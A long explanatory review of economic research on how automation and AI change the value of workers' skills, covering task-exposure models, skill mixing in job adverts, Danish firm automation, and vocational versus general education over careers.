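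Some evidence from earlier technology fits this account. Freund and Mann cite research by Dauth and co-authors on industrial robots in Germany, which found that workers who stayed with their firms tended to move to more productive tasks and earn more, while those who left tended to lose. The model also reproduces the rise in the value of social skills that other economists have measured since the 1980s and 1990s. Neither test shows that the model's projections for language models are right, because they also depend on ratings of which tasks machines can do.

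### When machines take over a job's expert tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) ask how partial automation affects an occupation rather than the individuals within it. They define expertise as the ability to perform a task that requires training or certification. In their model, workers differ only in their level of expertise. A worker can do any task at or below their level but none above it, and must do every task in their job that a machine does not.

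Suppose expertise runs from 0 to 100, with workers spread evenly along the scale, and a job has tasks at levels 20, 50 and 80. Only a fifth of workers are qualified, because the job requires the ability to do the hardest task. If a machine takes over that task, half of all workers can do what is left. More people enter the occupation, and pay falls. If the machine takes over the easiest task instead, only a fifth of workers can still do the job, and they spend more of their time on work that few others can do. Each of them produces more, and pay rises.

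Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work was easy to computerise. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, but they also solved problems that required specialised knowledge. Computers took over the recording and reconciling, leaving the clerks with the problem-solving. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices, which required more training than the rest of their job. Once computers took over those tasks, the clerks were left mainly with counting, stocking and weighing goods.

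| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: employment | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

A simple exposure score would have treated the two occupations alike. Changes in employment are also a misleading measure of how workers fared, because the shrinking occupation became better paid and the growing one became worse paid.

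The model does not fully explain the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Removing an easy task does not disqualify anyone, so employment in the model falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number may plausibly have fallen because computers made each clerk so productive that firms needed fewer of them. The difference matters to clerks who lost their jobs, because they do not benefit from higher pay for those who remain.

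### Testing the argument on 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in official job descriptions, so that they didn't have to judge each task themselves. Experts tend to have special words for things that other people rarely discuss, so a word counts as a sign of expertise if it is rare in ordinary English and appears mostly in one field. "Elasticity" qualifies because it is used mostly in economics, while "pernicious" is used in too many fields, from law to literature. The researchers also adjusted the scores using a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know, so that old-fashioned words such as "mop" wouldn't be treated as technical.

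They then compared each occupation's tasks in a 1977 government dictionary of jobs with its tasks in O*NET in 2018. They used a language-processing method to match tasks with similar meanings and identify which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. An occupation's pay rose relative to others when it lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones, and fell when it lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones.

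Employment, by contrast, grew in occupations that came to need less expertise and shrank in those that came to need more. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks tended to grow and pay higher wages, as if demand for their work had risen.

These changes could have had causes other than automation, so Autor and Thompson also used only what each occupation was like beforehand to calculate how its expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. The calculation predicted falling pay where the routine tasks had been the expert ones and rising pay where they had been the inexpert ones. This helps to explain why computers reduced employment in routine jobs without consistently reducing pay in those jobs.

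### How expertise differs from specificity

Expertise refers to how demanding a task is, and specificity to how few occupations need the skill. The two often go together, as in surgery, but not always. Speaking is a general skill, yet arguing a case before the Supreme Court takes great expertise. Running an unusual packaging machine is a specific skill that takes little expertise, since it might take a morning to learn and be useless in any other job.

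The word-based measure does not completely separate expertise from skill specificity. It gives a high score to words confined to one field, so it could rate an easy task with unusual vocabulary as expert and give a low score to a difficult task described in plain words. Evidence that automating "expert" tasks lowers pay is therefore partly evidence about specific skills, but it is hard to say how much.

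Autor and Thompson's model differs most from the experience of actual specialists when they have to leave their occupation. In the model, an expert can do every less demanding job, so losing an expert occupation means moving down a single scale of expertise. An actual specialist may be unable to do many of those jobs. A dental technician with years of training could not simply start work as a bookkeeper. The single scale keeps the model simple, but it leaves out most of the adjustment cost that the German and Swiss studies of job loss found for workers with specific skills.

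A specialised job seems most at risk when automation takes over the tasks that require its rare skill. If software handled a dental laboratory's orders and records, technicians could spend more time making crowns, and their skill would still limit who could do the job. If a machine made the crowns, the technicians might be left with checking and packing them, which many people could learn to do. They would then face lower pay in their own occupation and still have few other occupations to move to.

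### When AI makes a task easier instead of taking it over

A technology can weaken a specialist's position without automating anything. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model AI as able to automate a task, make everyone faster at it, or reduce the skill it requires, which they call simplification. Experiments in which less skilled workers gained the most from using AI suggested simplification.

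In a simplified version of the model, a worker who has the skill a task requires produces 100, and one who falls short produces proportionally less. If the task requires a skill of 8, someone with a skill of 8 produces 100 and someone with a skill of 4 produces 50. If AI reduces the requirement to 5, the first worker still produces 100 but the second now produces 80. The skilled worker is as productive as before but faces more competition, which lowers the price of the work.

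Workers in this model also learn on the job, by doing tasks that demand more skill than they have. When choosing an occupation, they weigh its pay against what they would learn in it. Simplifying a task can therefore leave them worse off later, because they learn less from it. The worker with a skill of 4 has less to learn once the task requires 5 instead of 8.

Althoff and Reichardt used the same American survey as Freund and Mann, but started from direct measures of workers' skills, which they grouped into five kinds. Language models rated how far AI could automate, speed up or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, average wages rose by 28 per cent, and wage inequality, measured as the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages, fell by 24 per cent.

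Simplification caused most of the fall in inequality, while automation and faster work caused most of the rise in average pay. Verbal skills lost the most value, and manual and mathematical skills kept much of theirs. Among university subjects, engineering and architecture became more valuable, and law, political science and philosophy less so. Average skill levels fell because people had less reason to learn, and this offset some of the wage growth.

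These gains depend heavily on who uses AI. The main scenarios assume that everyone does, but less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt added adoption costs that were higher for these workers, the wage ratio fell by 15 per cent instead of 24, and average wages rose by 0.3 per cent instead of 28. The finding that AI reduces inequality is therefore much more robust than the finding that it raises average wages.

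Simplifying jobs could hurt specialists by letting other people into their occupation, but it could also help them by lowering the requirements of jobs they could not do before. A specialist whose own skill stayed hard to simplify while other jobs became easier would keep the higher pay and lose less if displaced. If that skill were simplified first, the specialist would lose the extra pay for it, though other jobs might open up later.

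### Why the models disagree

All three models imply that workers in equally exposed jobs can fare very differently, and that technology can help newcomers by removing the need for a skill that kept them out. Autor and Thompson find, as do Althoff and Reichardt, that occupations which become easier to enter tend to grow while their relative pay falls.

| | Freund and Mann | Autor and Thompson | Althoff and Reichardt |
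|---|---|---|---|
| How workers differ | Skill at each of 38 groups of tasks | One level of expertise | Five kinds of skill |
| Whether skills change | No | No | Yes, through work |
| What technology does | Takes over tasks | Takes over tasks | Takes over, speeds up or simplifies tasks |
| Main source of differences in pay | Whether workers are good at the remaining tasks | Whether the remaining tasks need expertise | Whether less skilled workers can now do the work |

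The two studies disagree most clearly about automation itself. Freund and Mann project that automating tasks creates large winners and losers. Althoff and Reichardt find that it barely changes relative wages, because it leaves people's comparative strengths much as they were. Part of this disagreement probably comes from how each study measures skills. Freund and Mann's model has 38 separate skills, so someone can be excellent with records and poor with customers. Althoff and Reichardt's model derives performance at every task from five skills. This makes such unevenness less likely, so it matters less which task a machine takes over.

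How much workers gain or lose also depends on how freely they can choose among the remaining tasks. Freund and Mann assume that workers spread the time a machine frees up across the other tasks in proportion to those tasks' old weights, whatever the workers are good at. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers divide their time based on their skills. A clerk who is poor with customers but good at training new staff would lose less in a firm that let the clerk do more of the training.

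The models also assume that a job's remaining tasks stay together. *Expertise* defends this assumption with the example of travel expenses, which professionals usually have to claim themselves because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Other tasks are easier to separate. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes strong bundles of tasks, which survive when AI takes over one part, from weak ones, which AI can split to leave a narrower job. If client work and court work were a weak bundle, a law firm could give them to different people once a machine handled the documents. A lawyer who was good at only one of them would then be better off than Freund and Mann's model implies.

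The gains from partial automation also depend on enough demand for the remaining work. A firm has ten lawyers who each spend half their time on documents and half with clients. If a machine takes over the documents and clients want no more attention than before, the firm needs only five lawyers, however good the other five are with clients. Freund and Mann assume that demand responds strongly to price, so that a 10 per cent fall in the price of an occupation's output raises sales by about 23 per cent and total spending by about 11 per cent. If demand responded only a quarter as strongly, sales would rise by about 5 per cent and spending would fall by about 5 per cent. Autor and Thompson also assume that spending rises when an occupation becomes more productive.

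So far, the changes these models describe are hard to find in workers' accounts of their jobs. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports no detectable average effect of early generative AI use on the tasks that European workers say technology has added to or removed from their jobs.

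## Is technology making jobs narrower or broader?

Technology may be making low-skill jobs broader while lowering the requirements of the jobs most exposed to AI. American job adverts increasingly ask for skills that used to appear only in adverts for other occupations, especially in low-skill work. Overall requirements have fallen more in occupations highly exposed to AI, which are mostly high-skill, than in others. The studies measure breadth in different ways, so these findings conflict less than they seem to.

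### How specificity scores go out of date

A specificity score describes an occupation at one point in time, so today's score may not show who will be vulnerable in ten years. In the earlier made-up labour market, the mechanic needs writing at level 1, arithmetic at level 2 and machine repair at level 5, and has a specificity of 0.66. Suppose new machines require mechanics to read data and write reports, so the job now needs writing at level 4 and arithmetic at level 3, the same as clerical work. The mechanic's specificity falls to 0.30, and the clerk's falls from 0.27 to 0.14 even though clerical work has not changed.

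The lower score applies to the mechanic's job, but not necessarily to the mechanic. A mechanic who never learned to write reports is as far from clerical work as before, and is no longer a perfect match even for repair jobs, because the cosine distance between the old repair job and the new one is about 0.10. Broader requirements can therefore make an occupation look safer while leaving some of its workers with fewer options. Braxton and Taska found such losses among displaced Americans.

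### Skills borrowed from other occupations

In *Occupational Skill Mixing Under Breakthrough GPTs*, Li (2026) studied American job adverts from 2010 to 2024. The data came from Lightcast, a labour market company that sorts the requirements in each advert into more than 33,000 skills. Li calls a skill "mixed" if an occupation's adverts listed it in 2024 but not in 2010, and another occupation's adverts already listed it in 2010.

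On average, 47.6 per cent of the skills in an occupation's 2024 adverts were new to that occupation, and almost all of these came from other occupations. Li describes the 45.4 per cent figure for these mixed skills as a share of the new skills, but it is consistent with "almost all" only if it is a share of all skills.

Mixed skills were most common in low-skill work. Between 48 and 62 per cent of adverts for farm workers, craft workers, machine operators and elementary occupations such as cleaning asked for at least one mixed skill, compared with 28 to 38 per cent of adverts for high-skill occupations. Skills mostly spread from high-skill jobs to low-skill ones. Computer and analytical skills spread more than expected from their share of all skills, and routine skills spread much less.

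When a skill spreads to more occupations, it becomes more general, which tends to make the skill bundles that include it less specific. This fits with the rise of general and nested skills between 2005 and 2019 that Hosseinioun and colleagues found.

Part of the increase comes from Li's definition of a mixed skill. No skill could count as mixed in 2010, so the number could only rise from zero. Longer adverts, or more of them, would also increase the number of skills found, even if the jobs stayed the same. Professionals' adverts probably listed more computer and analytical skills in 2010, so fewer of these skills could later count as new for professionals.

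### A more even balance of skills

Li's "mixing index" avoids some of these problems. It measures how evenly an occupation relies on a few broad types of skill, using the cosine similarity between the occupation's ratings and a set of equal ratings. The index is 1 if all the ratings are equal and falls as one type of skill dominates. An earlier version of the study, *Optimal Skill Mixing Under Technological Advancements* (Li, 2023), gives the example of maids and housekeeping cleaners, with O*NET ratings converted to a scale of 0 to 1.

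| | Analytical | Computer | Interpersonal | Mixing index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 2018 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.98 |

Between 2005 and 2018, the average American job became more balanced across these three types of skill, rising 12.4 percentiles to about the 62nd percentile of the 2005 distribution. Changes within occupations accounted for 9.7 of those percentiles, and the rest came from people moving into more balanced occupations. Job adverts showed a smaller rise of 5.2 percentiles between 2007 and 2017. High-wage occupations changed least.

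### Did new technology cause the mixing?

To test whether technology was responsible, Li looked for patents on "breakthrough general-purpose technologies" (the GPTs in the 2026 study's title, unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT), such as robotic forklifts and drone navigation. A patent qualified if its wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, and if patents from an unusually wide range of fields cited it. Li matched the patents to the technologies that O*NET lists for each occupation, then compared local groups of workers before and after their first exposure.

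| Effect over six years | Low-skill occupations | High-skill occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mixed skills | +14% | +5% |
| Hourly wages | +2.7% | No clear change |
| Employment | +8.5% | No clear change |

Li argues that these technologies add to low-skill work instead of replacing it. For example, a warehouse that installs a digital logistics system needs workers who can use its screens as well as move goods. The rise in both pay and employment resembles Autor and Thompson's finding that occupations that gained tasks tended to grow and pay more. In Li's model, which was fitted to the data, about three-quarters of the technology-driven increase in mixing came from skills becoming more useful in combination.

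The effect on the number of mixed skills depends on how much weight large groups of workers receive. When Li weighted the groups by employment, exposure to the technologies reduced the number of mixed skills by about 13 per cent in the sixth year, but the mixing index still rose. The evidence that technology made skill requirements more balanced is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased the number of mixed skills.

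### What AI exposure does to requirements

Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, came to a different conclusion about AI. They used O*NET's ratings of about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge, which they call capabilities. For each capability in each occupation, they multiplied the required level by the capability's importance and calculated how the product changed between 2011 and 2025.

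They measured each capability's exposure to AI in two ways:

- Benchmark scores: they took the best scores that AI companies' models achieved on 383 tests between 2023 and 2025. A language-processing model matched each test to the capabilities with the most similar descriptions, and each capability received the average score of its tests.
- Publications: they searched AI Topics, an archive of research and news about AI, for terms related to each capability and counted the publications that had accumulated since 2011.

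In both cases, they gave more weight to capabilities that were more important in the occupation.

The two measures correlate only weakly across individual capabilities (0.24) but strongly across whole occupations (0.79). Deductive reasoning has the highest exposure by benchmark scores, and stamina has the highest by publications. Cantarella and colleagues attribute stamina's ranking to interest in robotics, but their search terms for it included "sustained performance", which could also describe a computer. Chemistry has one of the lowest benchmark scores, even though language models are good at science, so the text matching probably misses some of what they can do.

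The table shows how a 0.25-point increase in exposure, on a scale of 0 to 1, was related to changes in requirements.

| | Benchmark scores | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for one capability, compared with others | +0.5 points | +0.44 points |
| Overall requirements of an occupation, compared with others | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |

Cantarella and colleagues conclude that AI raises the proficiency jobs require in some capabilities but narrows the range of capabilities required. The two rows can have opposite signs because they make different comparisons. Suppose reasoning is more exposed to AI than stamina, and requirements in two occupations changed as follows:

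| | Reasoning | Stamina | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician (high exposure) | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| Roofer (low exposure) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Requirements for reasoning held up better than those for stamina in both jobs, but requirements fell more overall in the more exposed job. The statistician's job now requires less reasoning than before, even though exposure is associated with a more positive change in reasoning requirements. Cantarella and colleagues found widespread declines in requirements between 2011 and 2025, so exposed capabilities may have declined less than others rather than increased.

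The result for individual capabilities also depends on the importance ratings. When Cantarella and colleagues measured only the change in level, the estimate based on benchmark scores fell by more than half and was only weakly significant. The estimate based on publications was indistinguishable from zero. Exposed capabilities seem to have become more important relative to others, but there is little evidence that workers have to be much better at them.

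Cantarella and colleagues measured breadth by combining the ratings for all capabilities, so a job that required the same capabilities at slightly lower levels would count as narrower. The overall fall in breadth therefore does not show that jobs required a smaller range of capabilities. The fall was statistically clear for abilities, such as memory and stamina, but not for skills or knowledge considered separately.

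AI may not have caused the changes either. Language models came into wide use only near the end of the period, and the 372 occupations compared also differ in other ways. Cantarella and colleagues controlled for education, age, industry and starting requirements, but they describe the results as associations.

### Automation in Danish firms

Data from individual firms can show more directly how job requirements change after a company automates. *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand* (Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder, 2026) examines Danish firms that made an unusually large investment in machinery, defined as at least €15,000 and more than four times the firm's yearly average. It analyses 58,728 job adverts that these firms posted between 2010 and 2021.

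A firm's demand for a skill can change because it advertises for different occupations or because it asks for different skills in the same occupation. Suppose 40 per cent of a firm's adverts are for managers and 60 per cent are for clerks, and soft skills such as teamwork make up 50 per cent of the skills in managers' adverts and 30 per cent in clerks'. The overall share is 38 per cent. The firm then divides its adverts equally between the two jobs, and the share in managers' adverts rises to 54 per cent. The overall share is now 42 per cent, an increase of 4 points:

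- Between occupations: 2 points come from advertising for more managers and fewer clerks.
- Within occupations: 1.6 points come from the new requirements for managers.
- Interaction: 0.4 points come from the two changes happening together.

In this example, changes within occupations account for 40 per cent of the total. Hellsten and colleagues compared the three years before each investment with the three years after it and found that changes within occupations accounted for 14 to 39 per cent.

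| | Soft skills | Hard skills usually learned in higher education | Other hard skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Administrative and service workers | 31% | 34% | 39% |
| Production and elementary workers | 27% | 29% | 35% |

These percentages compare the sizes of the three components, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. They do not show the size of the total change, which was small for production workers. They also describe what happened around the time of an investment, but do not show that the investment caused it.

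To estimate the effect of automation itself, Hellsten and colleagues compared firms that had just invested in automation with firms that invested later. Automation raised the share of soft skills in adverts for managers and professionals by about 8 percentage points. In the year before automation, soft skills made up 43 per cent of the skills in these adverts and 54 per cent in adverts for production workers, so the increase made the requirements for managers and professionals more like those for other jobs. The effect did not appear when the researchers identified automation from imports of machinery, which cover fewer firms.

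Automation did not clearly change job adverts for production workers. Firms hired fewer of these workers and trained more of their existing ones, adding about 5 courses a year for every 100 workers. Metalwork and welding were among the most common courses, so the work may have changed in ways that the adverts did not show. Automation raised the number of skills per advert only for administrative and service workers, and left it about the same for managers and production workers.

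### Do the studies conflict?

| | Li | Cantarella and colleagues | Hellsten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | US job adverts, 2010–2024, and O*NET from 2005 | O*NET, 2011–2025 | Danish job adverts, 2010–2021 |
| Technology | Inventions with wide uses | AI | Machinery |
| Measure of breadth | Skills new to the occupation, and balance between skills | Combined rating of all capabilities | Number of skills per advert |
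| Result | Broader, especially in low-skill jobs | Lower requirements in more exposed jobs | Little change in most jobs |

A job's skill requirements can become more balanced while falling overall. If its ratings for three skills change from 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3 each, its mixing index rises from 0.82 to 1, but its total rating falls by a quarter. Li would count this job as more mixed, while Cantarella and colleagues would count it as narrower.

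The American studies also find their largest changes in different occupations. Mathematicians and statisticians are among the most exposed to AI in Cantarella and colleagues' data, while dishwashers and textile pressers are among the least. Li found the most mixing in low-skill jobs. The two studies are therefore compatible, since cleaning could have become more varied while statistical work came to require less overall.

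Timing may also explain some of the difference. Li repeated the O*NET analysis for 274 occupations with updated ratings in 2005, 2011 and 2018, and most of the increase in mixing came before 2011. Cantarella and colleagues' data start in 2011, so they would not cover that earlier increase.

The two studies also use ratings from different people, even where both rely on O*NET. Li chose items that workers rate in surveys. Cantarella and colleagues find a clear fall in only one group of capabilities, O*NET's abilities, which job analysts rate. Workers may notice new parts of their job before analysts do, or may exaggerate how much the job involves.

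Adverts have a different weakness, since employers can ask for skills that the job hardly uses. Li cites earlier research which found that employers ask for more in recessions, when they have more applicants to choose from. That is unlikely to explain Li's results, because unemployment was much higher in 2010 than in 2024.

The Danish study fits less easily with Li's. Li found that changes within occupations caused nearly four-fifths of the increase in mixing, compared with at most 39 per cent of the change in skill demand in Denmark. Li also used narrower occupational categories for this calculation, which would normally make the share smaller. One likely reason for the gap is that Li's figures cover 13 years and the Danish ones only a few years around each investment. A firm can change whom it hires fairly quickly, but an occupation may take much longer to change.

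Studies also disagree about low-skill work. Li found that new technology brought more mixed skills and more employment, while Hellsten and colleagues found little change in requirements and less hiring. The technologies differ, and Li studied local labour markets rather than the firms that adopted them. Workers could lose jobs at a firm that automates while similar jobs grow elsewhere in the area.

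### O*NET's uneven updates

O*NET updates about 110 of its roughly 970 occupations a year, by Li's count, so updating them all would take almost nine years. In version 25.0, more than 45 per cent of occupations still had ratings from before 2018. O*NET gives priority to occupations with many workers, high demand or changing work, so changes in small occupations can go unrecorded for longer.

Cantarella and colleagues left out occupations whose ratings had not been updated in 2013 or later. For the others, they used the most recent rating if there was none for 2025. A rating from 2014 could therefore stand in for 2025, although it could not reflect any effect of language models.

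Uneven updates can also distort specificity scores. Suppose two occupations began to require data analysis in 2020, but O*NET has updated only one. Their skill bundles will look less alike than before, even though the jobs have changed in the same way. Using only recently updated occupations would avoid this problem, but it would leave out many of the jobs a displaced worker could move to.

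## Does general schooling protect workers better than vocational training?

General schooling seems to help people stay in work later in life in some countries but not others, while vocational training usually makes it easier to start working. These results are an imperfect guide to the effects of automation, because some vocational courses are fairly broad and some academic degrees teach skills that go out of date quickly.

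### Why vocational skills might age badly

Vocational education prepares students for a particular kind of job, such as plumbing or office administration. General education teaches widely useful subjects, such as mathematics and writing, and leaves more job training to employers. A new plumber can therefore do useful work sooner than someone who has just left an academic school. But if plumbing changes 20 years later, the plumber may find it harder to adapt.

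Krueger and Kumar (2004), in *Skill-Specific rather than General Education*, built this idea into a model of economic growth. In the model, general education is costly but enables workers to operate new technology. Firms adopt the technology only if the extra profit exceeds the cost of adopting and running it. A country whose policies favour vocational education therefore grows more slowly than one favouring general education, and the gap widens when technology advances faster.

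A 2003 version of the study suggested that vocational education may have served Europe well in the 1960s and 1970s, when technology changed slowly, but held back its growth in the 1980s and 1990s. The follow-up, *US-Europe Differences in Technology-Driven Growth*, also considered rigid labour markets and product regulation, and still gave education policy a major role. Both studies cover whole economies, so they do not show what happens to individual workers as they age.

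### Employment at different ages

In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015) looked for this effect among individuals. They used a literacy survey carried out in 18 countries between 1994 and 1998 to compare men aged 16 to 65 who had finished at least secondary school. Their main results cover 10,615 men in 11 countries with large vocational systems.

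In the simplest estimate, men with general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job at age 16 than men with vocational education. The gap shrank by 2.1 points with every ten years of age and closed at about 49. Past that age, men with general education were more likely to have a job than men with vocational education. In an estimate that adjusted for literacy scores, the reversal came at 54.

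People do not choose their schooling at random, and those who choose general education tend to have higher literacy scores. Hanushek and colleagues dealt with this by studying how the employment gap changes with age. For example, men with general education might be 8 percentage points less likely to have a job at 25 and 5 points more likely at 60, a swing of 13 points. If greater ability adds 4 points to their employment at every age, schooling alone accounts for gaps of −12 and +1, and the swing is still 13 points. The age at which the gap reverses is less certain than the swing, because it depends on the size of the gap at each age.

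This reasoning fails if the difference in ability between the two groups has changed over time. Academic schooling has expanded, so older men who received it may have been a more select group. Hanushek and colleagues therefore controlled for literacy scores and mothers' education, and compared men with vocational education to similar men with general education. The gap still moved in favour of general education as men got older. They also found no clear change with age in the link between literacy and type of schooling.

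The table shows how many percentage points the gap moved towards general education for each additional ten years of age. The 11 vocational countries include the three apprenticeship countries (Denmark, Germany and Switzerland), where many students combine school with work at a firm.

| | All men | Only men with a job or looking for one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 countries with little vocational education | No clear change | – |
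| 11 vocational countries | 2.2 | 1.0 (not statistically significant) |
| 3 apprenticeship countries | 5.1 | 2.4 |

Leaving out men who had retired or stopped looking for work cuts the effect by more than half. Some of the original effect could therefore come from people who wanted to retire early. Hanushek and colleagues think the smaller figures are too low, because older people who lose their jobs in countries such as Germany often move from unemployment into early retirement.

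The pattern also differs between the 11 vocational countries. In separate estimates, the shift towards general education was statistically significant in only five of them: Denmark, Finland, Germany, Slovenia and Switzerland. In Hungary and the Netherlands, the gap hardly changed with age.

Physical wear does not seem to explain the German result. Hanushek and colleagues used a much larger German survey from 2006 to compare men within 88 occupational groups. After they excluded jobs that involve a lot of heavy lifting or standing, men with general education still overtook those with vocational training at about age 43.

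### What happened after Austrian plant closures

Hanushek and colleagues also studied plant closures in Austria in the 1980s, because workers do not choose when their plant closes. They compared 3,417 men who lost their jobs with 21,504 similar men who did not. The records did not include education, so they used blue-collar work as a stand-in for vocational training and white-collar work as a stand-in for general education. The table shows how much lower the displaced men's employment was than the other men's over the next ten years.

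| Age at closure | White-collar | Blue-collar |
|---|---|---|
| 35–39 | −21% | −8% |
| 40–44 | −19% | −9% |
| 45–49 | −21% | −5% |
| 50–55 | −26% | −33% |

Blue-collar workers fared better than white-collar workers until about age 50 and worse after that. But the result for the oldest workers depends on how the loss is measured. In percentage points, closures reduced their employment by about the same amount in both groups. Older blue-collar workers were less likely to be in work even without a closure, so the same fall was a larger share of their employment. For example, a 15-point fall is a 30 per cent loss for a group that would otherwise have had 50 per cent in work, and a 21 per cent loss for a group that would have had 70 per cent.

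White-collar work is also a weak proxy for general education. Even by a broad definition, only 46 per cent of white-collar workers in Austria had a general education. The comparison may therefore reflect differences between manual and office work more than differences in schooling.

### Earnings and later training

Workers with vocational education lost their advantage in pay earlier than their advantage in employment. In Germany, men with general education began to earn more than men with vocational education at around 30. Hanushek and colleagues added up lifetime earnings, discounting later years. The total was higher for general education by 24 per cent in Germany and 6 per cent in Denmark, but higher for vocational education by 8 per cent in Switzerland.

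They suggest that general education was worth less in Switzerland because its economy grew more slowly and so probably changed less. Swiss output per person grew by 1.1 per cent a year from 1970 to 2000, compared with 2.1 per cent in Denmark and 2.2 per cent in Germany. This fits Krueger and Kumar's theory, but three countries are too few to test it. The lifetime totals also rely on the estimated gap at the start of a career, which is the part most affected by differences in ability.

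Training during adulthood could explain some of the late advantage. In the apprenticeship countries, men with general education became more likely than others to receive job-related training as they got older. They may have kept their jobs because they went on learning, not because their schooling had made them more adaptable. If so, more training for older vocational workers could reduce the gap. Bode and Gold (2018), in *Adult training in the digital age*, report that 49 per cent of highly educated adults in 28 countries had trained in the past year, compared with 12 per cent of those with little education. They recommend public programmes that teach general skills, because employers have more reason to pay for skills that workers need in their current jobs.

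### Studies that find a smaller effect or no reversal

A newer survey confirms the average pattern but not the special role of apprenticeships. Forster, Bol and van de Werfhorst (2016), in *Vocational Education and Employment over the Life Cycle*, analysed 2012 data on about 110,000 men and women in 22 countries. Men with general education overtook those with vocational education in employment at age 45, and women did so at 36, though the difference became statistically significant only at later ages.

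Forster and colleagues found no sign that the advantage of vocational education faded faster in countries with more vocational students or more apprenticeships. The pattern was similar in Germany and the United States, although Germany has a large apprenticeship system and the United States has very little vocational schooling. In the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, which both have strong vocational systems, people with vocational education stayed ahead throughout their careers.

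*Vocational vs. General Education and Employment over the Life-Cycle* (2016) used the same international survey and found the strongest reversal in apprenticeship countries. Its disagreement with Forster and colleagues probably comes from how the researchers compared countries. Forster and colleagues tested whether the effect grows steadily with the size of the apprenticeship system across all the countries, while the other paper singled out the countries with the most apprenticeships. A large effect in a few of those countries could make the reversal strongest in that group without producing a steady trend across all the countries.

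Another weakness of all these comparisons by age is that people of different ages in the same survey were born in different years. A man who was 60 in 1995 trained around 1950. If vocational schools were worse then, or if his generation entered a weak labour market, he might be out of work for reasons that will not affect today's young people when they are 60.

Rözer and Bol (2017), in *Labour market effects of general and vocational education over the life-cycle*, used Dutch surveys of more than a million people between 1996 and 2012 to compare people who were the same age in different years. They could not completely separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year.

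In the Dutch data, people from narrow courses had an employment advantage that shrank with age, but people from broad courses were not less likely than them to be unemployed at any age. Narrow courses did lead to lower-status jobs, and the gap in status grew over a career. The two international studies also found no reversal of the employment advantage in the Netherlands, so the result may reflect something about the country as well as the better method.

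Rözer and Bol found that these effects of age had changed little, if at all, over the period. If technology was changing faster and making specific skills obsolete, the disadvantage of narrow courses should have grown. The Dutch result therefore gives little support to the idea that technology causes the disadvantage.

### Why "vocational" does not mean "specific"

Rözer and Bol measured how specific a course is by how strongly its graduates cluster in the same occupations. By this measure, medicine is very specific even though it is a university course, while sociology graduates go into many different jobs. A Dutch vocational course in business economics and accountancy is also much broader than medicine.

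Hanushek and colleagues treated all university degrees as general education, so a dentist counts as generally educated and an office worker who did an apprenticeship does not, even though the dentist's skills are more specific. Commercial office work was among the most general occupations in the Swiss study of job loss. Swiss training curricula also mix rare skills with widely used ones.

The disadvantage vocational graduates face late in their careers is weak evidence that specific skills age badly, because vocational and academic graduates also differ in the industries they enter, how physical their work is and how much training their employers offer. The clustering of graduates in a few occupations is also an imperfect measure of how specific their skills are, since doctors may cluster in medicine partly because the law keeps other people out.

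### Technical degrees that go out of date

University courses can also teach skills that lose value quickly. Deming and Noray used American job adverts from 2007 and 2019 to measure how fast each occupation's skills change (*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, 2020). For each skill, they calculated the change in the share of an occupation's adverts that asked for it. The occupation's score is the sum of these changes, with falls counted as positive. If the share asking for one programming language rose from 5 to 25 per cent and the share asking for another fell from 10 per cent to zero, the two changes would add 0.3 to the score.

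Computer occupations scored 4.8, schoolteachers scored 1.6, and the average was 3.0. In 2019, 47 per cent of adverts for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been rare or unknown in 2007. In computing and engineering, adverts for senior jobs were as likely to ask for new skills as adverts for entry-level jobs, so experienced workers faced the same demand as beginners.

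Deming and Noray explain the effect on pay with a simple model. A worker learns on the job each year, but part of what the worker knows also becomes obsolete:

earnings in year t = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is the career's basic rate of pay, H is the skill learned in education, a is the amount learned each year and Δ (delta) is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose H is 100 and a is 10 in two careers. In the slow-changing career, w is 1 and Δ is 2 per cent, while in the fast-changing one, w is 1.4 and Δ is 3 per cent.

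| | Slow-changing career | Fast-changing career | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 140 | 40% |
| Year 11 | 163 | 206 | 26% |
| Year 21 | 200 | 228 | 14% |

The worker in the fast-changing career still earns more in year 21, but the advantage has shrunk by almost two-thirds. Survey data for 2009 to 2017 show a similar pattern. Graduates in computer science and engineering initially earned about 45 per cent more than graduates in subjects such as education and the humanities, but only 33 per cent more by age 50. Business graduates' advantage fell from 38 to 20 per cent, while graduates in the natural and social sciences did better relative to others as they got older.

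The decline in the pay advantage comes from the jobs, not the degrees. Among people who worked in computing or engineering without a degree in either, the advantage fell from about 40 to 20 per cent within a decade. Among graduates in these subjects who worked in other fields, it grew with age. They may have learned things that stay useful elsewhere, or they may have been more able to begin with.

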